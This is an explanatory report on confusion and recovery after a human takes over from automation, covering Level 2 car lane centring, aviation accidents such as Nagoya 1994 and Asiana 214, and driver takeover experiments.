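# Confusion and recovery after a human takes control of an autonomous system

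## What happens when a human takes control

Automated systems that drive cars, fly aircraft or carry out tasks on a computer usually let a person take back control. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined this change of control since at least the early 1980s, at first in process plants and cockpits and later in cars. The change can take a fraction of a second, but its effects last longer. Some of the machine's functions may keep running, the person may be wrong about which ones, and regaining steady control and a correct picture of the situation takes time.

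An *intervention* is any human action that takes some or all control from an automated system, whether or not the person meant it to. An *override* is an intervention in which the person acts directly on the controls (a wheel, pedal, stick or keyboard) while the automation is active. Turning the wheel against automatic steering is therefore an override, while switching the steering off with a button is an intervention but not an override. *Recovery quality* is how safely, steadily and completely the person and machine then return to a safe state in which the person knows what the machine is doing. Recovery is incomplete if, for example, a car is back in its lane but the driver wrongly thinks it is steering itself.

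### A motorway example

Suppose a driver is travelling on a motorway at 110 km/h, about 30 metres a second. Lane centring keeps the car in the middle of its lane, and adaptive cruise control holds its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. This is *partial automation*, Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, and the driver must supervise it all the time. The timings below are illustrative, but the car behaves like a real one. According to Tesla's 2020 manual for the Model 3, even a slight turning force on the steering wheel cancels Autosteer, the company's lane-centring function, but leaves Traffic-Aware Cruise Control active.

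At zero seconds, a strip of tyre comes into view 120 metres ahead. At 1.5 seconds, the driver turns the wheel, which cancels lane centring. Chimes sound and an icon on the screen turns grey, but cruise control stays on. At about four seconds, the car passes the debris with two wheels over the lane marking. A second later, the driver checks the mirrors for vehicles alongside, and by six seconds the car is back in its lane. The driver loosens their grip, as they have for the past hour, and waits for the car to centre itself.

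Nothing is steering the car, but its speed holds at 110 km/h and the gap to the van in front stays constant, so it feels much as it did before the swerve. If the car points even one degree away from the line of the road, it drifts sideways at about half a metre a second. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it would reach the line in less than two seconds. The car crosses the line just before eight seconds. At nine seconds the driver notices, steers back, sees the grey icon and works out what has happened. The steering settles at about twelve seconds.

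A *mode* is a state of the system that determines which functions are active and how it interprets an input. From the sixth second to the ninth, the car was in a mode that controlled only speed, but the driver believed it was in one that also controlled steering. *Mode confusion* is this kind of mismatch between the active mode and the mode a person believes is active. The driver's confusion came from their *mental model*, a person's internal account of how the system works and what it will do next. In this driver's mental model, lane centring comes back after a swerve.

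The motorway driver's belief was reasonable, because it would have been correct in some other makers' cars. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, compared Tesla's Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with cruise control, with other makers' Level 2 systems. The other systems it tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then reactivated it without any further action. The chimes and the icon might have corrected the driver's belief, but a driver in mid-swerve has other things to attend to, and the icon, which is the lasting part of the cue, is easy to miss. In a more recent Tesla manual, the steering-wheel icon in the corner of the touchscreen is blue when Autosteer is steering and grey when it is available but not steering.

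### How a takeover begins

On the motorway, the human decided to take over. People who make that choice have usually seen something or dislike what the machine is doing, so they start out knowing at least one relevant thing. They may still be wrong about how the machine will respond.

In other cases the system issues a *takeover request*, a signal that the human must resume control. These requests are central to *conditional automation* (Level 3), in which the car drives itself within set conditions and the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, distinguish scheduled requests, such as one before a motorway exit, from imminent ones, such as when the automation can no longer cope because the lane markings have faded. A scheduled request gives the driver time to prepare, but a driver who has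 been reading must still notice the signal, put the book down and stop thinking about it before they can steer well. That driver is *out of the loop*, meaning that they have not been controlling or closely monitoring the process and so lack current knowledge of it.

Sometimes an automated function stops without warning, and the driver has to infer this from the way the car moves. Other cases fall between a silent dropout and a proper request to take over. An older Tesla Model S manual tells drivers who see a certain Autosteer message to "take over steering immediately". This has the form of a request, but it gives the driver little or no time. The number of seconds between the signal and the loss of the function is what matters to the driver. When that number is zero, the signal only announces that the function has stopped.

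All of these cases assume that the person knows control has passed, which is not true of an unintended override. A driver might lean on the wheel while reaching for a drink, turn it hard enough to disengage automated steering, and carry on supervising a function that is no longer running. NHTSA identified 55 crashes of roughly this kind in its detailed review of Autopilot cases, 43 of them less than five seconds after the override. It said the driver "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" deactivated Autosteer. This is a plausible inference from vehicle logs, which record steering force and changes of mode but not what the driver believed. Tesla evidently took the possibility seriously, as a recall notice that RepairPal reproduces includes, among the circumstances that may raise the risk of a crash, a driver who "fails to recognize when Autosteer is canceled or not engaged".

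The motorway driver falls somewhere in between, because they meant to steer but not to cancel lane centring for the rest of the journey.

### Four clocks

After a human takes control, several things have to recover, and they may recover at different times, so it helps to time each one separately.

The input clock measures *takeover time*, which runs from a takeover request, or from the event that requires action, to the first effective human control input. On the motorway, takeover time was 1.5 seconds. This clock is the easiest to read because an instrumented car can register small movements of the controls. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest thresholds of two degrees of steering-wheel movement or five per cent of pedal travel. Crossing a threshold shows that the driver did something, but deciding whether the input was effective also requires judging whether it was the right thing to do.

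The control clock measures *stabilisation time*, which runs from the first human control input until control stays within a stated band around that person's normal manual performance. For the motorway driver, it ran from 1.5 seconds to about 12, about seven times as long as the driver took to make the first input. The car was back in its lane at the sixth second, but stopping the clock then would have been too early. Researchers have not settled where the band should lie or how long control must stay within it. In their table of suggested measurements, Wintersberger and colleagues mark the end point for vehicle stability "TBD".

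The surroundings clock runs until the person has regained *situation awareness*, which means perceiving the surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. The motorway driver knew about the debris at once but did not check the neighbouring lane until the fifth second, when the swerve was nearly over. Wintersberger and colleagues propose glances at the road and then at the mirrors as a sign that awareness has returned. These glances are a reasonable but imperfect proxy, since a driver can look in a mirror and still misjudge the speed of the car in it. Wintersberger and colleagues also observe that few studies include this interval, although in their view a driver without situation awareness is not truly in control.

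Finally, the machine clock runs until the person correctly knows which functions are on, which are off and what the next input will do. It stopped at nine seconds on the motorway. In an unintended override, it may start before the person notices that anything has happened and may still be running when the car leaves the road. This knowledge is worth timing separately from situation awareness, which is sometimes defined to include it, because the motorway driver had an accurate view of the traffic at the sixth second but was still wrong about the car.

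The different parts of recovery also affect one another. On the motorway, the driver could not regain steady control while leaving the steering to a function that was off. A part that is complete can also be undone. For example, if lane centring comes back on without the driver noticing, a driver who correctly believed it was off is now wrong.

### Why a fast first input shows little

A person taking control can make a first input with very little knowledge. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants that much later work builds on, argued that an operator who has to act quickly can use only minimum information. Operators keep in their heads a running set of predictions and decisions about the process, which takes time to build up. Those who controlled plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for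 what the process was doing, but an operator called to an emergency doesn't have that time.

An operator who responds quickly may still control the process poorly. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. The finer parts of this skill, how much to move a control and when, fade without use. A former expert who has been watching an automated process may therefore take over promptly but make it oscillate. They may also be unable to tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last correction.

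In an experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that supplies decisions in a narrow field, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control the operator had kept beforehand was a major factor in the loss of awareness. They thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people take in less when they only watch decisions being made than when they make them. Because the task was a navigation decision, the result bears more directly on how long drivers take to regain awareness of their surroundings than on how they steer.

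Knowledge of the machine became a separate research subject through work on airliners. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, drew on studies of pilots in highly computerised cockpits to argue that adding modes gives the human supervisor the new work of tracking which mode is active and what the automation is doing in it. Without support for that work, new kinds of error appear. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is carried out while the device is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats it as a joint failure of user and system, because the user must lose track of the mode and the system must interpret the same input differently in different modes. A possible case is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. According to a summary by SA Technologies, Endsley's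 consultancy, the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees.

A prompt first input is necessary for a good recovery but is a poor measure of one. If the debris is four seconds away, a driver who acts after five is too late, however well they understand the situation. A fast input is also some evidence that the driver is alert, since takeover time seems to depend more on mental than on physical processes, according to a 2015 study by Zeeb and colleagues that Wintersberger and colleagues cite. But Zeeb and colleagues argued a year later that response times do not represent the quality of a takeover. A driver who checks the mirror for half a second before steering will respond more slowly and may well be safer. With some systems, turning the wheel to avoid the debris also switches off lane centring, which creates another problem for the driver.

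### "Takeover" and "handover"

Studies name these intervals inconsistently. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving and traced the inconsistencies to 73 of them. The standards also define terms inconsistently. Suppose a car issues a takeover request eight seconds before it reaches its limits, and the driver touches the wheel after two seconds and starts steering after two and a half. In the 2013 paper by Gold and colleagues that made the term popular, "take-over time" is the warning the driver gets, so it is eight seconds. In the SAE's 2016 definitions, it ends when the automation deactivates, which coincides with hands on the wheel or feet on the pedals, so it is two seconds. In a 2020 document from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), it ends when the driver actually intervenes,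 so it is two and a half seconds. The ISO document also uses the term "take-over mode" for the car's behaviour.

"Handover" is also used inconsistently. Some researchers use it for what the automation does to pass control to the driver, others for the driver passing control to the automation, and others as a synonym for takeover. Wintersberger and colleagues use it for the driver's whole return to control, and distinguish a "sufficient" handover, when the driver is physically able to drive, from a "full" one, when awareness and fitness to drive have also returned. The distinction is a good one and an early form of the idea of separate clocks, but they apply "handover" to the driver's work, while others use the word only for what the automation does.

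Maggi and colleagues propose using *takeover* when an agent takes back part or all of a task, and *handover* when an agent gives it up. They call the agent that requests the change the *initiator* and the agent that gets the request the *receiver*. This report follows their usage, and the human is the one who takes over unless stated otherwise. *Takeover time* means only the time to the first effective human input, and the *time budget* is the length of the warning before the system's limit. Separating takeover from handover also makes it possible to describe what went wrong on the motorway. The handover of steering was complete at 1.5 seconds. The driver took over the steering but let it go again at six seconds, without knowing that nothing else was steering.

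## What the machine keeps doing after an override

Nothing in the car malfunctioned when the motorway driver turned the wheel. The software applied its designers' rule for how steering force affects each function. In the best-documented aviation cases, too, the automation mostly did what its designers intended. To understand how an override goes wrong, it helps to trace what input the person makes, how that changes the system's state, what the machine then does, and how the result can cause harm.

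### One function stops and another continues

On the motorway, turning the wheel cancelled lane centring but not cruise control. This design makes sense because if the swerve had cancelled cruise control too, the car would have started to slow in front of the traffic behind while the driver was busy with the debris. The drawback is that the car still feels normal, which misled the driver.

The remaining function can also make things worse by working as designed. An Aeroflot Airbus A310 crashed in Siberia in March 1994 after the captain let his 16-year-old son sit in the left-hand pilot's seat. According to AeroInside's *Aeroflot A313 near Novosibirsk on Mar 23rd 1994*, the boy inadvertently disconnected the autopilot's roll channel, which controls how far the aircraft banks. The pitch channel stayed active and kept working to maintain altitude. In a bank, less of the wing's lift points upwards,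 so an aircraft must raise its nose to hold altitude, which slows it down. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, says the captain and the duty pilot, both at the back of the cockpit, did not at first understand what was causing the roll. By the time a pilot took the controls, the aircraft was out of control, and all 75 people on board died.

### A function stops and then comes back

Sometimes a function is suspended only while the person is acting. With ordinary cruise control, a driver can press the accelerator to exceed the set speed while overtaking, and the system slows the car to that speed again when the driver releases the pedal. Few drivers find this confusing, because they have seen it many times and usually want the function back. It becomes dangerous when someone stops acting for another reason, such as a tired arm, and the machine resumes something they were trying to prevent.

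In September 1993, the copilot of a Boeing 747-400 was flying the approach to Tahiti by hand while the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, controlled the speed. About 2.3 nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft reached the programmed end of its descent, and the autothrottle began a go-around, adding power to abandon the approach and climb. The copilot pulled the levers back to idle and held them there. By the BEA's account, he felt them pulling forward and tried to disconnect the autothrottle, but could not find the button. About two seconds before touchdown, one lever slipped out of his hand and its engine went to full thrust. The crew did not notice until the aircraft had stopped. The spoilers, panels that help keep a landed aircraft on the ground, did not rise, and the automatic brakes disarmed. The 747 left the runway and came to rest in the lagoon, but nobody was hurt.

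The display had been correct throughout, and the other pilot read the new mode aloud without comment. Holding the levers at idle had blocked the autothrottle's output but had not changed its mode, so the go-around command was still active when the copilot's grip failed.

### Two cars and the same swerve

Carmakers have to choose whether an override cancels a function or only suspends it. The table below applies two invented design rules to the motorway car. Under the *cancel rule*, steering switches lane centring off until the driver turns it on again. Under the *resume rule*, steering only suspends lane centring. The cancel rule's response to steering matches Tesla's 2020 manual, and the resume rule's matches what the US regulator found in other makers' cars, but neither rule copies a manufacturer's full logic. In the table, "both on" means lane centring and cruise control are on, and "speed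 only" means only cruise control is on.

| State before | Input | State after, cancel rule | State after, resume rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | Steering | Speed only | Speed only while the driver steers, then both on |
| Both on | Brake | All off | All off |
| Both on | Accelerator | Both on | Both on |
| Both on | Off button | All off | All off |
| Speed only | Steering | Speed only | Speed only, then both on if lane centring is waiting to return |
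| Speed only | Brake | All off | All off |
| Speed only | Accelerator | Speed only | Speed only |
| Speed only | Off button | All off | All off |
| All off | Any of the four | All off | All off |

Two drivers make the same swerve around a strip of tyre, and both loosen their grip at the sixth second. The cancel-rule car is controlling only its speed, so it drifts towards the line, while the resume-rule car is controlling both speed and steering again and returns to the middle of the lane. The rules differ only in how they treat steering, so a driver who changes cars could go for weeks without encountering the difference.

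The resume rule can also cause problems. If the driver touches the brake during the swerve, both cars end up in the all-off state. The resume-rule driver has learned that lane centring returns after a swerve, so they wait for it while the car controls neither steering nor speed. If there is more debris in the middle of the lane and the driver is deliberately keeping to one side, the car moves back towards the debris when they relax their grip.

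Because of the resume rule, "speed only" can also refer to two different states. Either the driver has chosen cruise control alone and lane centring will stay off, or lane centring is paused and will resume when the driver stops steering. Cruise control is the only function running in both states, so an icon that shows only what is running now will look the same, even though the car may behave differently a second later.

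Drivers make these inputs for many reasons besides emergencies. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which extends Autopilot to roads other than highways. Some disengaged the automation because they expected it to fail, but others did so to close a gap in traffic, to correct jerky steering, or because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users. The interviewees came from online communities of enthusiasts, and 91 per cent were men, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of reasons than of how common each one is. Still, if many overrides are this casual, drivers will often have no particular reason to check the screen afterwards.

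### The override selects a mode without the expected protection

An override can also leave a function on but in a mode where it no longer does what the person relies on it to do. This is harder to detect than a function that has switched off, because anyone who checks will see that it is on.

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco on 6 July 2013, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change speed, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below 2,000 feet, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back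 to idle and lowered the nose.

The pilot's correction stopped the climb and made the aircraft descend faster, but moving the levers also changed the autothrottle's mode. According to *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, a summary of the accident, the autothrottle had switched from controlling speed to controlling thrust when the pilot selected flight level change, and it switched to HOLD when he moved the levers to idle. In HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and does not control airspeed. Because the levers were at idle, the aircraft kept losing speed and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's summary.

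A 777 shows the autothrottle's mode as a short label at the top of each pilot's main flight display, but the NTSB found that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noted the change to HOLD. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that the pilot flying had not called out his selection of flight level change, and that the pilot monitoring was probably waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough to extend the flaps. The label was also poor, because a pilot in a hurry could easily take HOLD to mean that the autothrottle is holding the speed, when it holds only the position of the levers.

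The crew came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors, the displays that show a pilot what pitch and bank to fly, and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. The main purpose of these switches has nothing to do with thrust, but according to AIN, the autothrottle would have reset and controlled airspeed again if both had been off at the same moment. The two were never off together, so the autothrottle did not reset.

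Asiana accepted that the crew's failure to monitor airspeed was the likely cause. But it argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so even after a pilot put it in HOLD. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, according to KQED, which strengthens Asiana's argument despite the airline's obvious interest in sharing the blame. The safety board mainly blamed the pilots' mismanagement, but it also counted the autothrottle's complexity and Boeing's unclear training material as contributing factors, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

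### The machine has stored a setting

A machine can also leave behind a physical setting that keeps acting after the machine is switched off, unlike at San Francisco, where the problem was something the machine had stopped doing. A good example is the trim of an airliner's tail. When a pilot pushes or pulls the control column, the elevators move. These are hinged surfaces along the rear edge of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Trim slowly tilts the whole stabiliser so that the aircraft keeps its attitude without anyone having to push or pull. The autopilot on the Airbus A300-600 uses both. It deflects the elevator first, and the trim system then adjusts the stabiliser after a short delay, according to *Investigation Report 5x011-0/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

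On this aircraft, a pilot who pushed hard enough on the column could override the autopilot without disconnecting it. According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996), the force separated the autopilot's actuator from the elevators, and the actuator reconnected when the pilot let go. The autopilot kept control of the stabiliser throughout. If it was set to climb and the pilot pushed the nose down, it gradually tilted the stabiliser to oppose the elevators. The pilot then had to push harder to get the same result, and pushing harder led to more opposing trim.

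Interflug, an East German airline, nearly lost an Airbus A310 at Moscow on 11 February 1991 when the autopilot kept working against the pilot's override. The aircraft was going around on autopilot when the pilot decided that the nose was too high and pushed the column forward. The autopilot responded by trimming the stabiliser to 12 degrees nose-up. A force of about 33 pounds on the column would normally have disconnected the autopilot, but according to an NTSB letter of August 1994, this did not work below 1,500 feet in the landing and go-around modes. The pilot was still pushing when the aircraft climbed through 1,500 feet, and the autopilot disconnected.

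The crew now had manual control of an aircraft whose tail was set for a steep climb. The engines were at go-around power, which also pushes the nose up on this type, and the elevators could not overcome both. In the BEA's account, the aircraft stalled three times in a row, pitching down and pulling out at 2.5 g each time. The NTSB describes three severe pitch-ups, each ending near a stall. The pilot regained control by reducing engine power and corrected the trim only later. The aircraft landed safely.

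The NTSB observed that the trim wheel turned almost silently when the autopilot moved it, and that neither the A300 nor the A310 had an alert for a stabiliser moving against the pilot's command. The crew apparently did not realise that they were resisting the autopilot. They regained full manual control when the autopilot disconnected, but by then the stabiliser had moved most of the way to its limit. If the pilot's first hard push had disconnected the autopilot, the crew would have had much less trim to deal with.

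China Airlines Flight 140, an A300-600, crashed at Nagoya on 26 April 1994 after a similar conflict, but its crew switched the autopilot off themselves. The copilot was flying a night approach by hand and accidentally triggered the go-around lever at about 1,070 feet. Thirteen seconds later, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, probably to return to the normal descent path. The autopilots engaged in go-around mode while the copilot was pushing the column forward. Within 19 seconds, the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, its limit. The cockpit recorder picked up what was probably the copilot pressing his trim switch three times, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is engaged.

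The first officer disengaged the autopilots 31 seconds after they had come on. Two seconds later he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The stabiliser was still where the autopilots had left it. Six seconds after that, an automatic anti-stall function called alpha floor increased the thrust and pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and held the column fully forward, but the aircraft climbed. He then gave up on landing and added more power, the nose rose to 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

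At Nagoya, the mode display was correct and the captain read it. He twice told the copilot that the aircraft was in go-around mode, although the commission thought he may have believed at times that the copilot had cancelled it. But the mode display did not show him where the stabiliser was. Two indicators and two striped wheels on the centre pedestal showed its movement, but they were outside the pilots' normal view and the cockpit was dark. A warning sounded during long trim movements only when a pilot made them with the electric switch. The designers had planned the same sound for automatic trimming but then removed it.

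The crew may also have had good reason to think that pushing on the column was harmless. When the autopilot is capturing the radio beam that marks the descent path, the A300-600 allows pilots to assist it with force on the column. Depending on the mode and the height, the same push could assist the autopilot, disconnect it, or set off opposing trim. The commission suggested that experience of assisting the autopilot this way led the crew to believe they could override it in every phase of an approach. It also found the flying manual hard to follow on this point. The manual presented the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot but forbade pilots to use it on one that was working normally, so they would have to determine whether the autopilot was at fault before knowing whether to push.

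The BEA lists Nagoya among seven accidents and incidents in which pilots acted against automatic systems, often without knowing it. In another, at Helsinki in 1989, the crew of an A300 accidentally selected a go-around, pushed against the autopilot for ten seconds and later added go-around power with the stabiliser still nose-up. The nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. The crew recovered after moving the stabiliser to zero, a step the Nagoya crew never completed. In a third, at Paris Orly in September 1994, five months after Nagoya, an A310 reached a nose-up angle of 59 degrees with its autopilot off but its autothrottle on. The crew regained control at about 800 feet.

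A system can alert its operators to a stored setting, but the alert helps only if they act on it. In 2010, a Challenger 300 business jet climbing out of Moscow repeatedly displayed the caution "AP HOLDING NOSE DOWN", which meant the autopilot had to keep applying nose-down elevator. According to *CL30, en-route, north west of Moscow Russia, 2010*, the crew took no immediate action on an earlier warning of a trim failure, and two injured passengers went to hospital after the flight.

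### What a safe state has to include

At Nagoya, a human was flying the aircraft from the moment the copilot disengaged the autopilots, but the aircraft was close to being unrecoverable. "The human has control" and "the automation is off" are therefore incomplete descriptions of the state after an override. A fuller description has four parts.

The machine's state after an override includes the vehicle's position, speed and direction, and where these will take it if nobody does anything. It also includes the active functions, which are only those controlling something now, not all those switched on. Stored settings are earlier values that still have an effect, such as the angle of a stabiliser, a cruise-control speed or a selected altitude. Pending actions are what the machine will do later without a new command, together with what will trigger them.

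When the copilot at Nagoya disengaged the autopilots, the aircraft was passing about 700 feet and losing speed. The stored setting was a stabiliser at 12.3 degrees nose-up, and the pending action was alpha floor, which would add thrust once the wing met the air at more than 11.5 degrees. Disengaging the autopilots had changed only the active functions, and the danger lay in the aircraft's height and speed, the stored setting and the pending action. On the motorway at the sixth second, by contrast, the stored settings were harmless, being a speed of 110 km/h and a distance to the van. The problem was that the car was pointing slightly off line with no active function to steer it. Under the resume rule, the return of lane centring would also have been pending, and it would have helped. Software agents can have pending actions too, such as the remaining steps of a half-finished task.

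After an override, the vehicle is in a safe state if its motion is acceptable and will stay acceptable with the inputs the person knows they have to make. Functions, settings and pending actions matter because any of them can change the motion without a new decision by the person. Cruise control can safely stay on if the driver knows they are steering, but even with everything off, the state is unsafe if the driver is waiting for the car to centre itself.

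The mode display shows only part of what the machine is still doing, and sometimes shows it misleadingly. The commission found that on the A300-600, the words "GO AROUND" disappeared when a pilot selected a new vertical mode during a go-around, but the go-around function did not fully disengage until the pilot had also selected a new lateral mode. The manual did not mention this.

In January 1995 the BEA recommended that automatic systems either disconnect when a pilot's actions contradict them or clearly alert the crew to the contradiction. Disconnection is the stronger remedy if it happens before much opposing trim has built up, but at Moscow it happened late and the crew got back an aircraft that was already badly out of trim. In a fax to operators after Nagoya, Airbus had recommended disconnecting the autopilot as one of the best ways to leave go-around mode, but had warned that if a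 pilot did so after overriding it, the aircraft might be hazardous until they trimmed it back.

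## How the operator regains steady physical control

A driver who has just taken over may drive badly, so the car can swerve even with every automated function off and no stored settings. The driver may have their hands on the wheel but be unable to reach the pedals. They may turn the wheel by an amount that suited an earlier speed, or notice a hazard so late that they have to steer hard. Published estimates of how long drivers take to regain steady control range from five seconds to more than five minutes.

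### Getting into position

Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, tested 36 members of the public on a German test track. The car seemed to drive itself in traffic jams, but an experimenter behind a tinted window steered it from the back (the "Wizard of Oz" method). Participants watched a film, played Tetris, or read a text and typed a summary until the car signaled them to take over. After the last of three takeovers, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal an inflatable car in their lane.

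One driver, a 27-year-old student, was typing on a laptop in the dark and the rain, with the seat pushed back. After the request, the student put the laptop away, placed both hands on the wheel and pressed the button to switch off the automation. This took 6.21 seconds, slightly less than the average for that task. The student then tried to press the accelerator but could not reach it. They steered around the inflatable car with the left hand while pulling the seat forward with the right, and did not look in either side mirror.

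Of the 28 drivers whose video was clear enough to code, 46 per cent, after switching the automation off, moved the seat, turned off the interior light, or swerved without looking at the next lane. This category is broad, since turning off a light is much less serious than failing to check a lane. Takeover time does not include any of these actions because they happened after it had ended. Another driver would have hit the inflatable car if the hidden driver had not intervened.

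Drivers do much better if they can get into position before the hazard appears. In *Automation aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 Volvo employees followed another car around a Swedish test track and played a tablet game during 4.5 or 14 minutes of simulated automation. The takeover request came five to seven seconds before the car in front moved aside to reveal a simulated road-works zone marked with cones. Most drivers had their hands on the wheel within two seconds and had switched off the automation within three. After the longer period, four drivers let go of the buttons for switching it off too early and had to press them again.

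Nobody crashed. After taking over, the drivers began steering when they were 3.2 to 3.4 seconds from the cones on average, slightly earlier than the 3.0 seconds in the manual run. The car slowed a little first, possibly while they felt for the accelerator, and then went faster than in the manual run. Average peak sideways acceleration rose from 1.28 m/s² in manual driving to 1.57 m/s² after the longer automated period. Both averages are far below the threshold for an evasive manoeuvre, about 4 m/s², but the student with the laptop reached 3.69 m/s².

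Earlier simulator experiments had found larger effects. Pipkorn and colleagues cite one in which peak sideways acceleration was 1.7 times as high after automation as in manual driving, and another in which overall acceleration was two to three times as high. In those experiments the obstacle appeared at the same time as the request to take over, so some of the apparent poor driving may have been due to the time drivers needed to move their hands and feet. This explanation is plausible, but the track experiment cannot confirm it because it also differed from the simulator experiments in speed and realism. Every driver in the track experiment also did the manual run first, so practice with the cones may partly explain why they steered earlier after automation.

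### Steering for a different speed

Drivers learn how far to turn the wheel by feeling how the car responds, and they get no practice at this while the automation is steering. A given wheel angle puts a car on roughly the same curve at any speed, but the sideways acceleration on that curve rises with the square of the speed. Someone who handed over control at 55 km/h and takes it back at 110 km/h could therefore get nearly four times the sideways acceleration from the same wheel movement. The increase is usually smaller, because most cars turn less sharply at higher speeds.

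Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, imitated a change of speed by altering the ratio between the angle of the steering wheel and the angle of the road wheels. Kubota (2016) reported in Stanford News that the 22 participants drove on a track. After the change, drivers needed a significant period of adaptation to steer as they had before. They needed no such period when the researchers changed the steering torque, which determines how heavy the wheel feels.

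The researchers then restored the original steering for six more runs. The drivers who had experienced the altered ratio had to adapt again, and turned the wheel too little to complete a lane change, according to a news item from BGU, the university of co-author Ilana Nisky. She attributed the errors to implicit learning, in which a person's hands adjust only through experience, even if the person knows that the steering has changed. If she is right, a message that the car is now going faster will not be enough to correct the driver's steering.

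According to IOL's *Retaking control of autonomous cars is tricky*, nobody steered badly enough to leave the course. Another co-author, Lene Harbott, said in *Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior* (2016) that anyone designing a handover method would need detailed research on that method. The experiment tested one kind of handover in a Stanford research car, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it would be in a production car.

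### Seeing late and steering hard

A driver who sees a hazard late has to steer harder, even if they judge the steering perfectly. Suppose a car has to move two metres sideways, accelerating one way for the first half of the manoeuvre and the other way for the second half. The acceleration it needs is four times the distance divided by the square of the time, which is 0.9 m/s² over three seconds and 3.6 m/s² over 1.5 seconds. A small delay in noticing the hazard can therefore mean that the driver has to make an emergency swerve instead of a gentle lane change.

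*Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, describes a 2015 simulator experiment by Louw and colleagues that fits this account. After brief periods of automation, drivers reacted later to an obstacle and steered more aggressively than manual drivers. Those who had been able to watch the road during the automation reached lower sideways accelerations.

Watching the road does not guarantee a response. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable system on a test track for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the system did not avoid. Although reminders had been effective at keeping drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. They saw it but apparently did not realise in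 time that they had to act, probably because they expected the car to deal with it.

In the later cone experiment, a lead vehicle also moved aside to reveal an obstruction, but nobody crashed. The drivers had received a takeover request and had already switched off the automation, so they knew they were driving. The experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a clear transfer of responsibility matters at least as much as where the driver is looking.

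### How long drivers take to settle

Merat, Jamson and colleagues reported in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds after taking control to stabilise a car's position in its lane. Participants drove on a simulated motorway with gentle bends and a 70 mph speed limit, in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. Each time, the participant then drove manually for a minute.

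The car's position varied little for the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, much more between 10 and 15 seconds, and settled after 35 to 40. Steering corrections followed a similar pattern, with few in the first ten seconds. The car was probably steady at first because it was still following the line the automation had left it on, so a steady car is weak evidence that anyone is controlling it.

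Merat and colleagues started timing when the automation switched off, and estimated that drivers took about ten seconds to resume control. Stabilisation time was therefore nearer 25 to 30 seconds when measured from the driver's first real steering. The result shows when the curves flattened, but not when drivers returned to their normal standard, because the "baseline" drive was also automated for almost its whole length.

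Drivers seemed to regain steady control more easily when the automation switched off predictably. Their attention to the centre of the road was fairly steady after these switch-offs, but kept changing for up to 40 seconds when looking away had triggered the switch-off. The evidence on steering is less clear. Drivers made more small steering corrections after predictable switch-offs, which the researchers interpreted as better control, but this measure usually rises when driving is more demanding. The difference in lane position was not statistically significant. The paper reports on 37 drivers, but its statistics for lane position over time imply a sample of only about 20.

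Pampel and colleagues at Nottingham tested whether more notice would help. Sixteen drivers sat in a simulated traffic jam at 40 mph while the automation drove. They had either 5 or 50 seconds' notice that the automation would stop, and either played Tetris on a tablet beforehand or did not. They could not take control early, and the traffic cleared just before they had to drive.

With 50 seconds' notice, drivers sped up sooner. They averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute, compared with 60.7 mph with the short notice, though the gap had narrowed by the end of that minute. The researchers considered speeding up sooner a better adjustment to the open road. The longer notice had no clear effect on how steadily drivers kept their lane, so it seems to have helped them more with deciding what to do than with steering.

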